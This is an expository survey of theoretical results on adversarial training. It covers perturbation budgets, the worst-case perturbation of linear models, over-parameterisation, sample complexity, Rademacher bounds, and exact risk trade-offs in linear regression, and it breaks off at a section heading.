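# Open theoretical questions about adversarial training: budget, over-parameterisation and loss

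## What adversarial training does, and three questions asked about it in 2020

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to give the right output even when someone makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. The model learns from copies of its training examples, altered within a set limit to make the current model perform as badly as possible. Researchers have proposed many other defences since 2014, but Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, still ranks adversarial training among the "most effective and persistent". Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call it the most widely adopted method for finding a robust model.

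The usual illustration of the problem is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every pixel value of the photograph by 0.007, up or down according to a pattern they computed from an image-recognition network called GoogLeNet. This shift corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and a person sees the same panda before and after. GoogLeNet labels the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3%.

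Such tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results into a score. If an attacker moves each of d inputs by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This total grows with d even though each change stays the same size. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on logistic regression, a linear model, which they trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% after each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was moved by 0.25 in the worst direction. People can still read the altered digits.

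Random noise is a poor substitute for a worst-case perturbation of the same size, because on average it doesn't change the score. In the same paper, a small neural network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random shifts of plus or minus 0.25 per pixel, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

### The objective, the two budgets and the two errors

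Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method the form that most later theory uses. Write θ for the model's parameters, (x, y) for an input and its label, δ for a change to the input, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the model's output fits the label badly. With n training examples, adversarial training looks for the θ that solves

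min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε_train of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each example that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which finds parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses small. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a milder objective, weighting the ordinary loss and the loss on perturbed copies equally.

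The training budget, ε_train, is the largest change to an input that the model is trained to withstand. Its meaning depends on the norm, which is the way the size of a change is measured. A budget of 0.1 lets every input value change by up to 0.1 at once under the ℓ∞ norm, but limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.1 under the ℓ2 norm. After training, a real attacker has a test budget, ε_test, which may differ from ε_train because the engineer can only guess what it will be.

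Researchers evaluate the trained model using two kinds of error. The standard error is the probability that the model mislabels a fresh, unperturbed input. The robust error, also called adversarial error or adversarial risk, is the probability that some change to a fresh input within the test budget leads to a wrong label. Both count mistakes, whereas training minimises a surrogate loss, a smoother substitute for that count that an optimiser can work with.

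For a fixed model, the robust error never decreases as ε_test grows, and it equals the standard error at ε_test = 0. Changing the training budget ε_train produces a different model, so either error may go up or down.

The definition of robust error also assumes that the correct label stays the same when the input changes. This is reasonable for an image of a panda shifted by 0.007, but less so when the budget is large enough to carry an input across the true boundary between classes. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore separate "consistent" attacks, which don't change the true rule's score, from the rest. An error that counts only consistent attacks is never larger than the usual robust error, so part of any reported robust error may come from inputs whose correct label had changed.

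### What nobody could say in 2020

In *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020) observed that adversarial training worked in experiments but was poorly understood in theory, even for simple models. They asked how the standard and robust errors depend on the adversary's budget, both during training and at test time; how these errors depend on the over-parameterisation ratio, which for a linear model compares the number of input dimensions with the number of training examples; and how the choice of loss function affects the results. The introduction to the journal version, *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Linear Classification*, accepted in June 2023, still describes these questions as open, although by then the researchers had exact formulas for linear classifiers.

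Before training a robust model, an engineer has to choose ε_train without knowing ε_test, decide whether to collect more data or measure fewer inputs, and pick a loss. Trial and error is possible, but it takes a lot of computation, because every training step includes an attack, and it is unreliable. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, plot the accuracy of a linear classifier on two Gaussian clouds of points, which is about as simple as a classification problem gets. As the ℓ∞ training budget grows, accuracy on unperturbed inputs falls, then rises, then falls again, and the shape of the curve depends heavily on the amount of data per dimension. An engineer who tried two budgets and extrapolated from them could easily change the budget in the wrong direction. Real networks also have other settings to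 choose, and Sabelli notes that adversarial training is more sensitive than ordinary training to the learning rate, training time, weight decay and early stopping.

An upper bound on the error would be of limited help with these choices, because the setting with the smaller bound can have the larger error if the bound is looser for the other setting. Comparing settings requires the error itself, or something provably close to it.

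### The worst perturbation of a linear model

For linear classifiers, the inner maximum has an exact one-line solution, and nearly all the precise theory relies on it. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model predict the sign of the score ⟨x, θ⟩, the sum of inputs times weights. The margin y⟨x, θ⟩ is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the input lies further on the correct side of the decision boundary.

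A perturbation δ changes the margin from y⟨x, θ⟩ to y⟨x, θ⟩ + y⟨δ, θ⟩. Suppose that the loss depends only on the margin and decreases as the margin grows, as the logistic, exponential and hinge losses do (the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − margin), so at its flat end it stays at zero). The attacker who wants the largest loss then wants the smallest margin, and needs only to make y⟨δ, θ⟩ as negative as the budget allows. Hölder's inequality limits how far that can go: ⟨δ, θ⟩ is never larger in absolute value than ‖δ‖_p ‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ always reaches the limit. The norm ‖θ‖_q is the dual norm, which measures how much a perturbation of size one can move the score. For ℓ2 attacks it is the ℓ2 norm again, and for ℓ∞ attacks it is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute weights. The worst loss on an example is therefore

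L( y⟨x, θ⟩ − ε_train ‖θ‖_q ).

With weights (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, an ℓ2 attack lowers every margin by 0.5, because the ℓ2 norm of the weights is √(9 + 16) = 5. The attacker moves the two inputs by 0.06 and 0.08 against the weights, which lowers the margin by 0.06 × 3 + 0.08 × 4 = 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack can move both inputs by the full 0.1, so the margin drops by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. A point at (0.2, 0) with label +1 has a margin of 0.6 without an attack. The ℓ2 attack reduces the margin to 0.1, so the point is still classified correctly, but the ℓ∞ attack reduces it to −0.1 and the point is misclassified. The hinge loss rises from 0.4 without an attack to 0.9 under ℓ2 and 1.1 under ℓ∞.

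Every training point loses the same amount of margin, so the n separate attacks can be replaced by one number that depends only on the weights. Training is then a plain minimisation over θ. This problem is convex if the loss is convex as well as decreasing, in which case an optimiser can find the best solution without getting stuck at a local one. The same step simplifies the robust error, which becomes the probability that the margin of a new point falls below ε_test ‖θ‖_q.

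The squared loss used in regression rises on both sides of the target, so the worst attack may raise or lower the score. Sabelli shows that an ℓ2 attacker can shift the score by any amount from −ε‖θ‖₂ to +ε‖θ‖₂. For a convex loss, one of these two extremes always gives the largest loss. The attacker picks the one that moves the prediction further from its target, so a squared error of r² becomes (|r| + ε‖θ‖₂)².

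The term ε‖θ‖_q resembles the penalties on large weights that statisticians have long added to a loss. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that, in the ℓ1 case, an ordinary penalty is added outside the loss and never goes away, whereas the adversarial term is inside the loss and stops mattering for an example once the model is confident enough about it for the loss to flatten. With the hinge loss, the term vanishes when the original margin exceeds 1 + ε‖θ‖_q; with the logistic loss, its effect only fades. Two losses can thus respond differently to the same attack, which is one reason to expect the choice of loss to matter.

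### Why neural networks resist the same treatment

In a neural network, the input passes through several layers of non-linear units, and the most harmful direction of perturbation changes as the input moves. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no ReLU unit switches between on and off, the network is linear in its input and the dual-norm argument applies. A perturbation large enough to be useful switches some units, and the number of conceivable on-off patterns doubles with every unit added.

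Results in complexity theory support the suspicion that no shortcut exists. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves, relying largely on earlier work by Katz and colleagues, that computing the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard. This means no algorithm can do it efficiently for every network unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always approximate the size of the smallest harmful ℓ1 change to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) shows that proving an input has no adversarial example is coNP-complete.

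These results are about the hardest networks, and the ones people train may be easier. Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the allowed region. They started from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found many separate local maxima with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. They could not rule out a much higher isolated maximum, but gradient methods did not find one.

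That helps in practice but not in a derivation, because projected gradient descent returns a perturbation, and so a lower bound on the worst loss, but no formula in θ that a theorist could substitute into the outer problem. The outer problem is also non-convex. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives this as the reason that so many analyses still use linear models or other simplified settings.

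### The proportional limit

Even with the inner maximum solved, a trained linear model's error depends on the random sample it learned from. To get a definite number, theorists use the proportional limit, in which the number of examples n and the number of input dimensions d both go to infinity while the sampling ratio n/d (written as δ or α) stays fixed. If n/d = 2, for example, the problem might grow from 400 examples in 200 dimensions to 4,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions.

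Classical statistics more often holds d fixed and lets n grow, which makes the sampling ratio infinite and rules out studying what happens with too little data per dimension. The proportional limit keeps this ratio fixed, so data can remain scarce as the problem grows. Random fluctuations still average out, and the error converges to a single value. Formulas for that value are exact asymptotics, as opposed to bounds. They strictly hold only at infinity, but simulations in finite dimensions come close. Taheri and colleagues found tight agreement in 200 dimensions, averaging over 20 runs, and Vilucchio and colleagues found it in 500.

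The budget has to scale with the dimension d, the number of inputs. For example, 10,000 weights of 0.01 each have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so if the inputs are independent with variance 1, a typical score is also about 1 in size. The weights' ℓ1 norm is 100, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 would lower every margin by 10 and flip almost every prediction. Taheri and colleagues therefore divide the ℓ∞ budget by √d. Each input can then move by 0.001, which lowers the margin by 0.1 and flips some predictions but not nearly all. Vilucchio and colleagues use inputs of variance 1/d and shrink their budgets further to match, so a budget ε from one paper cannot be used directly in a formula from another.

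Exact results usually rely on the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) acknowledges that this is restrictive but defends it with universality theorems, which suggest that many other distributions lead to the same behaviour in generalised linear models. These theorems do support the assumption, but they concern linear estimation, and data such as photographs are still not Gaussian.

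### Two meanings of "over-parameterised"

A linear model has one weight per input dimension, so it is over-parameterised when the data have more dimensions than there are examples (d/n > 1). Taheri and colleagues used this definition to analyse their second question. Raising d/n at a fixed n also changes the data, because each new weight comes with a new input coordinate, which the adversary may also alter under an ℓ∞ attack.

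People who work with neural networks usually take over-parameterisation to mean more trained parameters on the same data. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separated the number of parameters from the input dimension d by using a random-features model. This is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and frozen, so that only the N weights of the second layer learn. In their proportional limit, N, d and the number of training examples n go to infinity together, and their over-parameterisation ratio is N/n. In one of their experiments, d is 100 and n is 300. A linear model on those data has 100 weights, so its ratio is fixed at one third. A random-features model can have 30 trained weights or 3,000, while the attacker still perturbs the same 100 input coordinates.

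Hassani and Javanmard remarked on the "rather conflicting messages" of earlier papers on over-parameterisation and robustness, only some of which were about linear models. Definitions of over-parameterisation can also differ, even at fixed dimension. Vilucchio and colleagues call a model over-parameterised when it has more features than the d hidden variables that generate the data, whatever the number of examples. With 300 examples, 100 hidden variables and 200 trained weights, a model is over-parameterised by their definition but under-parameterised by Hassani and Javanmard's.

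## What experiments and error bounds had shown by 2020

### Larger networks

Early experiments on over-parameterisation kept the data fixed and enlarged the network. Mądry and colleagues started with a small convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer, then repeatedly doubled all three numbers. Using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they trained each size of network separately on unaltered images, against a one-step attack, and against projected gradient descent. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

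When the training attack was strong, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers. An attack can't change a constant answer, and a very small network may be unable to learn anything better. The larger the network, the better it fitted the attacked training images. Training against the one-step attack didn't help at this budget, because the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

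On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues compared only two network sizes, a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. After adversarial training, the wide network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images and 45.8% of attacked ones correctly. After ordinary training, it classified 95.2% of unperturbed images correctly. They concluded that a robust classifier needs far more capacity than one that only has to be accurate on unperturbed images, because its decision boundary has to avoid the whole box of allowed changes around each example.

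*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputes this. In its experiments, widening a network improved resistance to gradient-based attacks but not to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which finds harmful changes by solving a different optimisation problem. Mądry and colleagues had tried the Carlini–Wagner loss on their CIFAR-10 network, which classified 46.8% of images correctly, about the same as under their own attack. That network's robustness was therefore not specific to one attack, but this doesn't show how a narrower network would have performed.

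Results from two network sizes can't show whether robust error keeps falling as parameters are added, levels off or passes through a peak. The steady fall in training loss on MNIST doesn't show this either, because a model can fit its training data better and still do worse on new data. In 2022, Hassani and Javanmard's random-features analysis gave an exact curve for robust error against the ratio of parameters to examples.

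### More data can reverse the effect on standard accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed images when there were few training examples. The improvement was clear on MNIST and less so on CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet. It shrank as they added data, and eventually the adversarially trained models became less accurate than ordinarily trained ones. This conflicted with a common view in 2018. Many researchers thought of adversarial training as an extreme form of data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of images to a training set, which would imply that it should improve accuracy on unperturbed images too.

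With the full CIFAR-10 training set, standard accuracy fell further as the ℓ∞ budget grew. Each row below uses the same budget for training and testing.

| Budget | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

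Ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 92.20%. On MNIST, standard accuracy was 99.31% with ordinary training and 99.36%, 98.99% and 97.37% with adversarial training at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The gain at 0.1 is five images in a test set of 10,000, so it could be chance. An engineer who expects an attack of 4/255 can't determine the best training budget from these figures, because Tsipras and colleagues changed the training and attack budgets together.

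They also constructed a classification problem in which some loss of accuracy is unavoidable even with infinite data. One input equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.95. Each of the d other inputs is Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean that has the same sign as the label. If d is 10,000 and each mean is 0.04 times the label, the average of these inputs has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.08 can shift each mean to −0.04 times the label, which makes the sign of the average wrong just as reliably. The same attacker can't flip the sign of the first input, because that would take a shift of more than 1.

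Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% standard accuracy on this problem has at most 19% robust accuracy. With infinite data, adversarial training with hinge loss and a penalty on large weights produces a linear classifier that uses only the first input and has 95% standard and robust accuracy.

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) doubted that this explained the results on photographs. The attacker in the constructed problem changes which label is most probable, but a tiny change to a photograph doesn't. They also pointed out that an adversarially trained network can label every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, with or without an attack. The network therefore has enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on the training data, and it loses accuracy only on new images.

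To show that scarce data alone can cause such a drop, they designed a one-dimensional regression problem. The true function is a staircase that rounds its input to the nearest whole number. Almost all the data lie at whole numbers, where the staircase coincides with a straight line. The attacker can move an input slightly to either side but never off its step, so the true function is both accurate and robust. The model is a flexible smooth curve trained with squared error, which makes the training problem convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

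With 40 examples, ordinary training finds something close to the straight line, which also predicts well on steps missing from the sample. Adversarial training has to flatten the curve around every example, and the resulting staircase predicts poorly on the missing steps. With 25,000 examples, the sample includes every step and adversarial training has the lower error. When Raghunathan and colleagues gave all the steps the same height, adversarial training had the lower error at every sample size they tried, because flattening the curve averages out noise in the labels.

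Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on amounts of CIFAR-10 data ranging from one fortieth to the full set, with budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. As the data grew, the standard error of adversarially trained networks came closer to that of ordinary ones, and the researchers extrapolated that the difference would vanish. Tsipras and colleagues had reported the opposite trend. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found no harm from adversarial training even with the full set, and they attributed Tsipras and colleagues' contrary result to networks that hadn't finished training. They also found that with one five-hundredth of CIFAR-10, adversarial training could be slightly better than ordinary training. The difference between the methods therefore doesn't move steadily in one direction as the data grows, even on this one dataset.

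An experiment with unlabelled images gave some support to the data-shortage explanation. Raghunathan and colleagues cite work by Carmon and colleagues, who labelled extra images with an ordinary classifier and then trained on them with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.7% and robust accuracy 62.5%, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% without the extra images. Standard accuracy was still well below the 95.2% from ordinary training, so if a data shortage is the whole explanation, closing the gap would take even more data.

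These experiments gave an obvious reason to study the ratio of data to parameters, but neither constructed problem can be used to predict where adversarial training starts to hurt rather than help on other data. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani soon derived such a reversal exactly for a linear model in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020). In that model, adversarial training lowers the standard error when there are fewer examples than dimensions and raises it when examples are plentiful.

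### How many examples a robust classifier needs

Networks are also less robust on new images than on their training images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Rice and colleagues later traced part of such gaps to training for too long. Schmidt and colleagues asked whether a robust classifier needs more examples than an ordinary one, regardless of how it is trained.

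One theoretical model consists of two Gaussian clouds of points in d dimensions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ* plus independent noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vector θ* has length √d, so its entries are about 1 in size. σ can be as large as c·d^(1/4), where c is a small constant.

A single example is enough for ordinary classification if the classifier's weights, w, are the example multiplied by its label. When σ is large, w consists mostly of noise and has length about σ√d. The score of a new point averages about d in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about σ times the length of w, or σ²√d. If σ = c·d^(1/4), the standard deviation is about c²d, so the ratio of the average to the standard deviation is about 1/c² whatever the dimension. For small enough c, the ordinary classification error is below 1%.

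An ℓ∞ attacker lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of that sum comes from noise and is of order σd, so the attacker can cancel a margin of d once ε exceeds about 1/σ, which is d^(−1/4) up to a constant. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n. The attack becomes harmless when εσ/√n is small, which requires about ε²σ² examples, or on the order of ε²√d.

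Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough for a robust error below 1% if ε is at most 1/4. They also proved that no method can succeed with many fewer. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half, as bad as guessing. The proof gives the attacker the best possible estimate of θ* from the training data. With so few examples, every coordinate of this estimate is smaller than ε. The attacker can therefore subtract the estimate from points of one class and add it to points of the other, which makes the classes indistinguishable to anyone who has seen only those examples.

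The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the distribution of the data as well as its dimension. In a second model, each coordinate of an input is +1 or −1 and matches the class label slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary classification, and linear classifiers again need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, and adding a similar rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robust training. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

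In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a large set of house-number photographs, Schmidt and colleagues varied the training and test budgets separately. For almost every test budget, the largest training budget they tried gave the best robust accuracy. This is a first hint that ε_train should exceed ε_test, but the experiments covered only a few budgets on three datasets and don't show by how much.

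The theorem is about the amount of data, but it can't give a curve of robust error against n/d. In the proportional limit, n grows as fast as d and eventually far exceeds √d, so the theorem puts the robust error below 1% for every fixed n/d. It also concerns a simple average of the examples, which has no training budget or surrogate loss.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, removed many of the special assumptions, allowing any noise covariance and any ℓp attack. They measured a problem's difficulty by the distance r between the two class means, in units of noise, after the attacker has moved them as close together as the budget allows. Two problems that are equally easy without an attack can differ greatly on this measure. For example, an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d erases the difference between the classes if the class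 mean is 6/√d in every coordinate, but barely matters in high dimensions if the mean is 6 in one coordinate and zero elsewhere.

Dan and colleagues constructed a classifier whose robust error exceeds the best possible by order e^(−r²/8)·d/n, apart from lower-order factors in r, and proved that no method can improve on this rate. Their classifier estimates the means and covariance and plugs them into a formula for the ideal robust classifier. The rate therefore describes how hard the problem is, and the error of an adversarially trained model may be quite different. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, as well as Taheri and colleagues, later calculated the adversarially trained model's error exactly for Gaussian clouds.

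### Bounds from Rademacher complexity

A more general approach bounds the difference between training and test loss for every model in a class at once. It relies on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit noise. Given n examples x₁, …, xₙ and random signs s₁, …, sₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the function f in the class that best matches the signs is the one that maximises (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ). The complexity is the average of this maximum over the random signs.

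For a loss between 0 and B, a standard theorem bounds the expected worst-case loss on new data, with probability at least 1 − η, by

(average worst-case training loss) + 2B·R + 3B √(log(2/η)/(2n)),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked out how an ℓ∞ attack changes R for linear classifiers. The attack lowers every margin by ε‖θ‖₁. Against random signs, this adds at most ε‖θ‖₁ times the absolute value of Σᵢ sᵢ, divided by n. A sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so the addition is about ε‖θ‖₁/√n.

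How large this gets depends on which weights the class allows. If ‖θ‖_p can be at most W, then ‖θ‖₁ can reach W·d^(1−1/p), with all the weights equal in size. The extra complexity is therefore at most

εW·d^(1−1/p)/√n.

Yin and colleagues proved a matching lower bound up to a constant factor, so the dependence on dimension is real. The extra term contains a factor of √d under an ℓ2 limit on the weights (p = 2), but not under an ℓ1 limit (p = 1). For 784 inputs, 10,000 examples, ε = 0.1 and W = 1, the term is 0.028 under the ℓ2 limit and 0.001 under the ℓ1 limit.

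Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the calculation to any ℓr attack. Their extra term is

(εW/(2√n)) · max(d^(1−1/r−1/p), 1),

again with a matching lower bound up to a constant. The dimension factor vanishes when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. An ℓ2 limit on the weights is therefore enough against ℓ2 attacks, while ℓ∞ attacks call for an ℓ1 limit. Even then, a term of εW/(2√n) remains. Awasthi and colleagues drew a practical recommendation from this: penalise the weights in the dual norm of the attack, or in an ℓp norm with a smaller p.

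Experiments agreed with the direction of these bounds. Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits at three resolutions (196, 784 and 3,136 pixels), rescaling the pixel values to keep each image's ℓ2 norm the same. The gap between robust training error and robust test error grew with the number of pixels. In separate experiments, an ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap for both linear classifiers and a four-layer network. Yin and colleagues also proved that, for networks whose weight matrices have a bounded product of spectral norms (the most that each matrix can stretch an input), the complexity under attack is at least of order ε√(d/n).

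These results address both the budget and the ratio of data to dimensions, but their formulas are too simple to match what adversarial training does. For a fixed limit on the weights, the extra term grows linearly with ε and falls steadily with n, so it cannot produce the falling and rising accuracy curve that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi later calculated, or a peak in the error at a particular amount of data. The matching lower bounds don't help, because they apply to the complexity of a whole class of models, and the model that training selects may do much better than the worst in the class.

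The loss function has even less influence on the result. For linear classifiers, the bound on R depends on the loss only through its steepest slope, which is 1 for both the hinge and the logistic loss. The bound therefore gives little reason to prefer either loss, even though they treat confidently classified examples differently.

### When more data hurts

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, found that more training data can raise the test loss, depending on the strength of the adversary. More data always lowers the loss when the adversary is weak, but when the adversary is strong, more data raises the loss, except perhaps for a short stage at the beginning. At intermediate strengths, the loss can fall, rise and fall again as data is added, a pattern known as double descent.

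Their analysis uses a linear loss, which is simply minus the margin. As Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi remark, this gives the trained model an explicit formula. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the training objective becomes

−⟨θ, u⟩ + ε‖θ‖₁,

where u is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Something has to limit the weights, or the objective could fall forever. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, the solution can be read off one coordinate at a time: the weight is +1 when uⱼ is above ε, −1 when it is below −ε, and 0 in between.

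A small example shows how more training data can do harm. Let one input have mean 0.5 times the label, with noise of standard deviation 1, and let the budget ε be 1. With a single training example, the weight has the right sign 31% of the time, the wrong sign 7% of the time, and is zero otherwise. With 16 examples, uⱼ is usually close to 0.5, which is below the budget. The weight then has the right sign only 2% of the time and is otherwise almost always zero, so the classifier ignores an input that would have helped on unperturbed data. The single example does better because noise can push uⱼ past the budget, and is more likely to do so in the right direction than in the wrong one.

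If the mean is larger than ε, more data moves the weight towards +1 and always helps. Combining inputs with means below and above ε can produce double descent. With means of 0.9 and 1.01 and a budget of ε = 1, the test loss first falls as both weights take the correct sign. It then rises as the weight on the weaker input goes to zero, and falls again once there is enough data to show that the other mean exceeds the budget.

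The linear loss makes this calculation easy, but it also removes most of the effects that the choice of loss could have. Because it never flattens, an example that the model already classifies confidently counts as much as one it gets wrong. The training set affects the weights only through its average, so it does not matter whether a linear classifier could separate the examples. The adversarial term also moves outside the loss and becomes an ℓ1 penalty, which removes the distinction that Goodfellow and colleagues had drawn between adversarial training and ℓ1 regularisation. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi later analysed convex decreasing losses at a fixed ratio n/d, and found that standard and robust accuracy can behave very differently from the linear case.

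## Linear regression in 2020: the first exact answer

Earlier work had mostly bounded the error that adversarial training converges to. In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani derived it exactly. They studied regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class, so they measured error as the average squared prediction error. This average is called the standard risk on unperturbed inputs and the robust risk on attacked inputs.

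The data follow a linear rule with noise. Each input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, and its label is y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ + w, where θ₀ contains the true weights and w is Gaussian noise. Training minimises the squared loss under ℓ2 attacks. The true weights keep the same typical size V as d grows, so the variance of ⟨x, θ₀⟩ is V²d, and the noise variance σ²d grows with it. Dividing all risks by d keeps them finite, with a signal power of V² and a noise power of σ². An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is small compared with the length of a typical input. When d is 1,000, that length is about 32, so the attack moves the input by less than 2% of it.

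### Robust risk from standard risk and the size of the weights

Let r = y − ⟨x, θ⟩ be the prediction error on an unperturbed input. As shown earlier, the worst ℓ2 attack turns r² into (|r| + ε_test‖θ‖₂)², which expands to

r² + 2 ε_test ‖θ‖₂ |r| + ε_test² ‖θ‖₂².

The robust risk is the average of this expression over new data. The last term is a constant, and the average of r² is the standard risk. That leaves the average of |r|. Since r = w + ⟨x, θ₀ − θ⟩ is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, it is itself Gaussian with mean zero. The average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with standard deviation 1 is

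2 ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 2/√(2π) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80,

so the average of |r| is √(2/π) times the standard deviation of r. Write R for the standard risk and N = ‖θ‖₂/√d for the typical size of a weight. After division by d,

R = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖₂²/d,

robust risk = R + ε_test² N² + 2√(2/π) ε_test N √R.

The formula holds for any linear model, however it was trained. Two models with the same standard risk can differ in robust risk only if their weights differ in size. The last term arises because the attacker pushes each prediction further in the direction of its existing error, so the same push raises the loss more when the model is less accurate.

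Only the factor √(2/π) depends on r being Gaussian. For any distribution, the average of |r| is at most the square root of the average of r². *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses this kind of argument to show that the robust risk lies between one and two times R + ε_test²N². With Gaussian data, the upper factor drops to 1 + √(2/π), or about 1.8.

### The Pareto curve

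Suppose the signal and noise power are both 1, ε_test = 0.5, and someone who knows the true weights multiplies them all by a factor s. Then R = 1 + (1 − s)² and N = s, which gives the following risks.

| s | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 0.2 | 1.64 | 1.85 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The true weights have the lowest possible standard risk, but an attack doubles it. Shrinking them by a fifth (s = 0.8) raises the standard risk by 4% and lowers the robust risk by 10%. Further shrinking lowers the robust risk by less and less, until it reaches its minimum of about 1.76 near s = 0.52. Below that, both risks rise because the model captures too little of the signal. At s = 0, the model predicts zero for every input, so an attack can't change its predictions, but its robust risk is still higher than at s = 0.5.

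Between s = 1 and s = 0.52, lowering one risk always raises the other. The pairs of risks in this range form the Pareto curve, and no linear model can do better on both risks at once. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one pointing in the same direction as θ₀ is closest to it, so it has the lowest standard risk and therefore also the lowest robust risk. So only shrunken copies of θ₀ can lie on the curve. Since the calculation assumes that θ₀ is known exactly, more data or computing power can't improve on the curve. The argument doesn't cover non-linear models.

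This trade-off depends strongly on label noise. With any noise, shrinking the weights slightly from s = 1 lowers the robust risk, because it barely changes the standard risk but immediately reduces the attacker's leverage. Without noise, the true model makes no errors for the attacker to enlarge, and shrinking creates some. The formula then gives the lowest robust risk at s = 1 for every budget below √(2/π), or 0.80, so the trade-off disappears. Sabelli also notes that least squares can have a budget threshold below which the true weights are the most robust.

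The trade-off also depends on the robust risk's assumption that an attack leaves the correct output unchanged. If the label changed with the input according to the true rule, the true model's robust risk would equal its standard risk of 1.00 instead of rising to 2.05.

### What adversarial training achieves with limited data

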